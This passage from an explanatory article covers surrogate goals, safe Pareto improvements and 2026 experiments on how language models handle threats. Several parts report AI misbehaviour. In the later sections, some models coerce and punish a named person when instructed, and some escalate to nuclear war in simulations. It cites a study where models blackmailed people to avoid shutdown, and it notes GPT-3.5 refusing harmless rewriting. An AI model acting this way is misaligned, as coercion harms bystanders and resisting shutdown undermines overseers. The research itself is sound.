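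Yudkowsky argues that the AGI would delete W. It would realise that people have a reason to write the number only because its own goals forbid it. If it builds a successor that doesn't mind the number, people will stop threatening to write it, which is a great improvement by W's standard. The successor would face threats of mass suffering again, but the AGI would accept that if it considered the piece of paper worse.

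Baumann adds that the AGI might instead give its successor a new decoy. The successor would then be safe from threats against people and from threats to write the number, so by the AGI's current goals this is even better than deleting W. But the successor would have the same reason to replace the new decoy with another.

One fix is to choose a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway. The AGI would then want its successor to keep preventing that event, even if nobody made threats. Developers would have to weight W carefully, or the AGI might neglect everything else to prevent the event. Yudkowsky only sketches this fix before turning to incomplete values, his preferred solution.

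Baumann doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. An AI could also care about keeping its new goals, although he admits it isn't clear how to build this in. Forbidding the AI to change its goals at all might stop it from making other changes for good reasons.

He also points out that an updateless agent, which chooses a policy in advance and sticks to it, may not need to change its goals. It will treat threats against the sphere as real if that is the best policy by its original goals, so there is no decoy to delete. But this policy would require Bob to pay Alice $1,000 to stop her lighting a lamp that he knows is harmless. A causal agent with his original goals would refuse once threatened. If Alice could foresee that refusal, she would threaten his money instead. The updateless version therefore works only if Alice believes that Bob will stick to his policy even when following it only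 loses him money.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal changes what happens when bargaining fails, but not the bargaining itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turned this into a general theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They imagine players who each send a representative to play a game for them. The players trust their representatives but can't predict what they will do, or even assign probabilities to it.

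Call the real game Γ, and the outcome when the representatives play it Π(Γ). The players could instead tell their representatives to play another game, Γˢ, with fewer options and different scores. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

*u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty*

where u gives every player's payoff by that player's own original values, and the inequality holds for each player. The improvement is strict if at least one player also has some chance of doing better.

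In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland chooses the row and gets the first payoff in each cell.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
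| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. Each commission then chooses whether to demand or refrain. If both demand, they go to war and each side gets −3.

The countries can do better by giving their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, although without armies it is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions now face these scores:

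| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These numbers match those in the part of the original game where both countries have armies. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that removing options nobody would choose doesn't affect how the representatives play, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the units of their payoffs. So if the commissions would have gone to war in the original game, they will both demand the desert without armies in the new one. Each country then gets 1 instead of −3. All other outcomes keep their value.

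The countries don't need to know how likely war was. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. If the commissions would have played that equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed regardless, Bobbesia would keep its army and gain 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players who submit programs that can read each other can sustain any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium. The proof requires that the original game would have given each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did.

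Their assumptions can fail. The labels may matter if one option is a natural point of agreement, and in most games representatives who can make commitments of their own might not avoid the options that look inferior. This is a serious restriction for threats between AIs, which depend on commitments. (*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also assumes that representatives play matching games alike, while *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the approach to deciding which game other people should play.)

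Sometimes only one player needs to change her representative's instructions, as with a surrogate goal. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players' robots share a resource. The first player's robot has an incentive to steal it, so the second player's robot guards it tightly, and both get less done. The first player can forbid her robot to steal and adjust its scores so that the remaining choices match the original ones. The second robot then does better by relaxing its guard, and both players are better off whichever projects the robots choose.

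One objection is that if only the first player can commit, she could just commit to whatever is best for her. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the others may be firmly disposed to resist such tricks, as many people are out of fairness or a desire for revenge, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. Baumann prefers neutral surrogate goals for a similar reason.

### Equal willingness to concede

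DiGiovanni calls a target with a surrogate goal "concession-equivalent" if it is as likely to give in to a threat against that goal as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that is very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. Bob meets this condition if he is as likely to pay when Alice threatens the $499 lamp as when she threatens to press the $500 button.

Alice then prefers to target the lamp, because it saves her a dollar whenever Bob refuses. Bob keeps his $10,000 in those cases, and neither has a reason to change what they demand or accept. This makes the surrogate goal a safe Pareto improvement however often Bob refuses. The improvement is only approximate, because Alice can demand slightly more now that her threat is cheaper.

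If Alice doubts that Bob is concession-equivalent, he can compensate her for the risk with a cheaper lamp. She only needs to believe that he has adopted a policy for threats, not that he has changed his goals in general. Such a policy might be easier to build into an AI than a general change of goals, and might interfere less with its other work.

### Whether both sides would agree

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each agent also has to want to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this problem for agents that do assign probabilities to what others will do. These agents use programs that can renegotiate. If two programs are about to reach an outcome that could be improved for both, each proposes a better one, and they switch if the proposals match.

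In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first assistant's employer values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second assistant's employer values them the other way round. Both value slot 3 at 1. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, they don't meet and both employers get 0. With renegotiation, the assistants could agree to meet in slot 3 whenever their demands clash. Similarly, two countries heading for war over territory could hold a lottery in which each country has the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war.

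DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that each agent expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for this. But there may be many possible improvements, and agents could fight over which one to choose. Their solution is for each program to announce a set of acceptable outcomes. Under further assumptions, this guarantees every agent at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

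For the meeting, this minimum is 1 for each employer, which is what either would get by giving way. If Alice can demand at most $1,000 from Bob, he is guaranteed $9,000, the same as if he had paid her. She is guaranteed the $10,000 she started with. Offering such a fallback doesn't encourage the other side to be stubborn, because the fallback gives them no more than they would get by conceding everything.

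These guarantees are strong, but they assume an idealised setting in which the agents can read each other's programs exactly and know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda lists several other weaknesses. The agents in the 2024 paper commit independently, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not depend on this. They must also be able to verify what a rival would have done if they had behaved differently. Some rivals might bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements at all. DiGiovanni also says that the 2024 algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

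The agenda also describes what Oesterheld calls a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals. The original theory shows that a safe Pareto improvement is better than letting representatives play the real game as usual, but not that it is better than every other instruction the players could give. Bob would be better off with the lamp than if he did nothing, but he might do even better with the trust that can't pay ransoms. The 2024 paper tries to close the gap by finding changes that make everyone better off whatever they would otherwise have done. Oesterheld also suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and making other commitments only afterwards.

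A target who expects a surrogate goal to protect him may refuse more threats. If Bob knows that Alice will only light a lamp when he refuses, he may refuse half of all threats instead of a fifth. Alice's average gain from threatening him then drops from about $700 to about $250, so she has less reason to cooperate with his surrogate goal. If she threatens his money anyway, his average loss from executed threats rises from $2,000 to $5,000. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with fire insurance take less care to prevent fires. DiGiovanni's agenda refers to a similar objection by the researcher Vojtěch Kovařík.

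DiGiovanni considers two rules that could prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent bargains as it would have if the other side hadn't taken part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it bargains as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

If Bob refuses half of all threats, whether against the lamp or his money, he satisfies participation independence. But if he would have refused only a fifth had he known that Alice would threaten his money, he violates foreknowledge independence. This is the version of Bob who loses $5,000, so foreknowledge independence seems to be the rule that would protect him from threateners who won't cooperate. But DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is unclear, and leaves open whether it is necessary.

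An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain has a reason to be careful, because it will hate the lamp. Its developers won't share that aversion, so they might train it to refuse threats more often because they expect any threat that is carried out to target only the surrogate goal. Oesterheld similarly warns about someone who plans to use an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years and therefore makes many decisions differently in the meantime.

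Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the AI would have to judge whether a change qualified, so the exception's safety would depend on that judgement.

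### Payments and outside bettors

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, ask how often safe Pareto improvements exist. In their version, the players first commit to what they will really do after each result of a symbolic game, then play that game, for example by writing down their choices on paper. The payoffs keep the same structure as in the original game, so the players should make the same choices, but every result is at least as good for both players as it was in the original.

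They find that this works more often if players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff or paying each other. In one version of chicken, the players get −9 each if neither swerves and 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The payoffs therefore total −18 for a crash and 6 for any other outcome. Payments between the players can't improve on this game, but a bet with an outsider can.

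The players agree that if they "crash" on paper, they will instead choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to whoever holds a certain contract, which leaves each with the same −9 as a real crash. They sell the contract to an outsider in advance. If each player drives on one time in six, as in one equilibrium of the game, the contract pays out one time in 36 and is worth two-thirds. The players share this price and still have the same reasons to swerve. This requires that the outsider can't influence the game and that the price doesn't change the players' beliefs about each other.

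Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and looked for safe Pareto improvements. Symbolic games with payments produced these improvements substantially more often, and with larger gains, than earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because there were more ways to divide the gains.

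Random games may not resemble extortion. The results also assume that the players are already in the game, whereas Alice can choose whether to threaten Bob. If they sold a contract on her timer at its full expected value of $2,100 and split the money, her average gain from threatening him would rise from $700 to $1,750. People in her position would then make many more threats. Baumann's requirement of neutrality guards against this, but a safe Pareto improvement doesn't have to meet it.

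### Surrogate goals and incomplete values compared

An AI with a surrogate goal keeps its full concern for suffering, so it will accept a 10% chance of death to avoid a 9% chance of mass suffering, and it will try to rescue minds that are already in agony. An AI with merged labels does neither. However, merged labels make threateners less likely to demand anything, whereas a neutral surrogate goal leaves them with as much to gain from extortion as before.

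The two proposals also fail differently. Suppose, as before, that a threat is 20% likely, and that the AI refuses it one time in ten with complete values and nine times in ten with merged labels. Suppose also that the threat becomes only 1% likely if threateners know the labels are merged.

| Chance that the AI refuses a threat of mass suffering | Threateners don't know about the change or don't believe it | Threateners know and believe it |
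|---|---|---|
| Complete values | 2% | 2% |
| Merged labels | 18% | 0.9% |
| Surrogate goal | 2% | Close to 0% |

If threateners don't believe in the surrogate goal, the AI is no better or worse off than it would be without one, provided the goal hasn't changed how it bargains. Merged labels that threateners don't know about, by contrast, make things much worse. If the AI's developers have made it refuse more often because they expected the surrogate goal to provide protection, it has the same problem as an AI with merged labels.

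A surrogate goal also needs more cooperation from threateners, who have to choose the harmless threat. A little spite can lead them to choose the harmful one. If Alice values each dollar Bob loses at one cent, destroying his $10,000 is worth $100 to her, and she will choose the lamp only if it is more than $100 cheaper than the button. A sadist would have no interest in the lamp. Merged labels don't depend on the threatener's goodwill in this way, but they wouldn't stop a sadist either.

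Neither proposal stops a threatener from coercing the people who run the AI. Baumann thinks humans may find it hard to change their own goals deliberately, though he mentions people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books as a debatable example of something like a surrogate goal.

Merged labels and surrogate goals also differ when a sign error reverses an AI's values. Merged labels leave the reversed AI with no reason to prefer suffering to death. A surrogate goal can distract it only if it would rather bring about the harmless event than mass suffering. A surrogate goal that stays inactive until someone makes a threat gives no protection, because the reversed AI could create suffering without waiting for a threat.

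Developers could combine merged labels with a surrogate goal. Some threateners would still use mass suffering against an AI with merged labels because it is the easiest threat for them to make. A surrogate goal that mattered to the AI as much as everyone's death could lead them to target that goal instead. The AI would still be too willing to risk mass suffering in its ordinary decisions, so the combination makes most sense for an AI that rarely has to make such decisions.

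## How language models respond to threats

In April 2026, researchers published what they believed was the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to someone harmlessly threatening to burn their own money as the models would if that person threatened to spend the same money on hurting the target.

In one scenario, David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company, ScamCo, wants him to pay for a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as wasting money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model is asked whether David should give in.

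Burning money is close to what Baumann means by a neutral surrogate, since the threatener can burn exactly the amount the ordinary threat would have cost. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote 101 scenarios like this one, and people checked each twice and corrected most. The researchers then asked each model about each threat 20 times, because a model may give in one time and refuse the next.

### Models that gave in to anything

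In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. They were not useful for the experiment because they already treated all threats alike. Other models, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest this happens because pointless threats are rare in the text models learn from. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the person being threatened probably has some reason to fear salty bread.

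A model that will pay to stop anything is very easy to extort. If Bob were 80% likely to pay Alice $1,000 to stop her eating a sandwich, she would gain $800 on average without having to spend $500 on pressing a button. Nobody would need to threaten such a model with suffering, and leaving suffering out of its goals wouldn't protect it, because it gives in even to threats that don't affect its goals.

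To get more useful behaviour, the researchers told the models to maximise expected utility for the person being threatened. They told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to empty or harmless ones, and gave examples of both. Because these instructions partly caused the behaviour that the researchers treat as normal, that behaviour is little evidence of how readily the same models would give in without them.

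### Four ways to build in a surrogate goal

The simplest method was to prompt the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of their own money exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user, and to ignore this surrogate goal in every other situation.

The second method was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which the researchers tried only on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one version, they used GPT-3.5's own answers to ordinary threats as the correct answers to the matching threats to burn money. In another, they used GPT-4's answers, discarding some so that the rate of giving in matched GPT-3.5's. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better. However, these answers never mention burning money, so the model learned to respond to a threat to burn money by reasoning about an ordinary threat, such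 as spreading rumours.

In the third method, a model first checked whether a text contained someone's threat to burn their own money. If so, it replaced that threat with an ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same amount, and left the rest of the text unchanged. It then answered the rewritten text in the usual way. In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless the publisher spends $300,000 more on promotion. In the rewritten text, the author threatens to leave for another publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

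The fourth method was the same procedure, with a version of GPT-3.5 that had been fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Suppose a model originally gave in to the ordinary threat in some scenario with probability p, and after the change it gives in to the threat to burn money with probability q. The researchers scored each method by

*the average of (q − p)² over all scenarios*

so a perfect surrogate goal scores 0. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

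With only 20 answers to each threat, chance alone creates differences. If p and q were both exactly 50%, the two observed rates would still differ by enough to give an average score of 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 points. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the noise:

*(observed q − observed p)² − (variance of the first set of answers ÷ 20) − (variance of the second set ÷ 20)*

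The corrected score is right on average, though it can come out slightly negative when a method works very well.

### What worked

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model the researchers tested. They also checked whether each method changed things it should have left alone.

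| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between burning-money threats and ordinary ones | Poor | Best | Close second |
| Response to ordinary threats | Changed | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Response to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat | A bit over 5%, or more than 10% if the model couldn't reason in writing first | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
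| Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests | Fell for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The figures for situations without a threat come from 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn, such as a fire approaching a house with cash inside. A model with a badly designed surrogate goal might rescue banknotes at the expense of more important things. The three-step procedure mostly avoids this because it leaves a text unchanged if the first step finds no threat. The fine-tuned models also received the surrogate-goal prompt in this test, which may explain some of their 9%.

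The prompt had odd side effects. Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, scored considerably lower on tests, mainly because it more often refused to answer. GPT-4's scores held up, but it became much more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting in the three-step procedure, so the researchers got valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The refusals are understandable, since the model has to turn a harmless threat into a harmful one. An AI that might face threats of mass suffering would have to imagine the worst thing a threatener could have bought with a pile of money in order to decide how to respond to a threat to burn it, and this is the kind of knowledge Yudkowsky wants to keep out of an early AGI.

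Small mismatches can also matter more than they seem to. Suppose Bob is 80% likely to pay when Alice threatens to press her $500 button, but only 77% likely to pay when she threatens to light the lamp. She prefers the lamp only if lighting it costs less than about $304. If he is 83% likely to pay for the lamp, she will switch to it, but he will lose more money to extortion. The squared difference is the same for both errors, although the first could leave the original threat in place.

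### What the experiment left out

The experiment used fixed pieces of text as threats, with no actual threatener. The results therefore show that researchers can make a target treat two kinds of threat almost alike, but not that threateners would choose the harmless kind. An actual threatener could study the three-step procedure and word a threat so that the first step missed it. The researchers suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract from a model with each kind of threat.

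The models also had only two answers to choose from. A business facing a negative advertising campaign could respond with a positive one, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Ordinary threats can also involve other people. A third party might help David fight the rumours, but would have no reason to care if ScamCo burned its own cash.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and early 2024 and are now several generations old. They were advising fictional people, and none of the scenarios involved anything close to astronomical suffering. The results are still encouraging for one part of the theory. DiGiovanni argued that a policy for responding to threats might be easier to build into an AI than a new goal. The three-step procedure is such a policy, because the model follows it without coming to dislike burning money.

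### Newer models under pressure

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied how strongly newer models can influence one another through persuasion, deception and coercion. The target models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemma 4. In most tests, a target model checked a request against written rules, while another model had instructions to pressure it and tools for penalizing it or a named person.

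Threats did little to sway the reviewers. Telling a model to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for deception and 19 for persuasion. The 6-point increase may be an overestimate, because reviewers under pressure had more opportunities to approve. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it was irrelevant to their decision, even if refusing put the named person at risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added that approving a request under coercion would itself be a failure.

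No reviewer gave the threat as its reason for approving a request. The threats may not have worked, and the reviewers may have been responding to the arguments that came with them. This fits the finding that Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never threatened a reviewer, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its attempts. But Smith and colleagues point out that people and states often use an argument as a face-saving excuse for giving in, and the reviewers might have done the same.

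Threats had much more effect when two models were arranging a meeting for their users. A model normally got its preferred time in 2.7% of negotiations, but this rose to 53.5% when it was instructed to coerce the other side. Up to 44.7% of the negotiations ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users. Most of these failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the other model turned down.

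The reviewers had to apply a fixed set of rules that didn't cover harm to a bystander, whereas conceding is a normal part of negotiation. This difference may explain why threats worked in the negotiation but not on the reviewers, and it would fit the claim that an AI with narrow task goals is hard to extort. But the two settings differed in many other ways.

None of these experiments tests whether leaving something out of an AI's values makes it safer from threats. The surrogate-goal experiment added a concern, and Smith and colleagues used models as their developers had released them. A test would need two versions of the same model that differed only in whether they considered one outcome worse than another. It would also need a threatener that could find out which version it faced and choose its threats accordingly. Researchers would have to count the threats the threatener made, the threats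 it carried out and the threats the model refused. If they counted only refusals, merged labels would look like a success even if they didn't make threats any rarer.

Such a test could use the loss of points in a game in place of suffering. The hard part would be changing one of a model's preferences without affecting the others.

### Models that make threats

Smith and colleagues told models to coerce others, and the models varied greatly in how readily they complied. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every review, and in 64–91% of their attempts they used a tool that put the named person at greater risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a threat in only 4 of 2,240 runs. Across all the models, attackers punished someone in 65% of the review runs in which they used coercion and made a conditional threat in 54%, so some punished before threatening or without threatening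 at all. The reviewers' refusals couldn't deter the attackers, because they had been instructed to apply pressure whatever the reviewer was like.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and secretly chose their real one, so they could bluff. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was also a small chance that an accident would replace a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader would know it was an accident.

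Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, their credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. This weakens the hope that credible threats rarely need to be carried out, and it fits Clifton's worry that a greater ability to make commitments could increase the losses from conflict.

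The game may have encouraged this behaviour, however, because every match had a winner and a leader who backed down risked losing. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 lost all its games when there was no deadline and won 75% of them when there was one, so its behaviour without a deadline would have been a poor guide to its behaviour with one. Payne describes it as apparently passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

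In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" cited by Smith and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that several leading models, placed in hypothetical companies, also resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. But Smith and colleagues note that stating a threat is only one part of coercion, and that a threatener also needs the power to hurt someone.

### Tests of commitments

A model could cause conflict without threatening anyone if it made a rash commitment. In his research agenda, DiGiovanni plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. He also plans to check whether models reject these improvements because they misunderstand the other side's incentives, and whether they are too confident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would begin with ordinary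 conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually to richer simulations such as Payne's.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced a first brief report on models' willingness to make these commitments. The Center is also building a benchmark to test how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements, but says it has very few people to work on the agenda. Its separate research on the personalities of language models now focuses on malevolent ones. This is relevant to threats because a spiteful AI might carry them out even when doing so harms its own interests.

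DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he isn't sure how well findings about current models will apply to future ones. If he finds failures, he would first try simple remedies, such as having a model read about the subject before it negotiates. He is wary of broader changes to how models bargain, because they could have large, harmful side effects.
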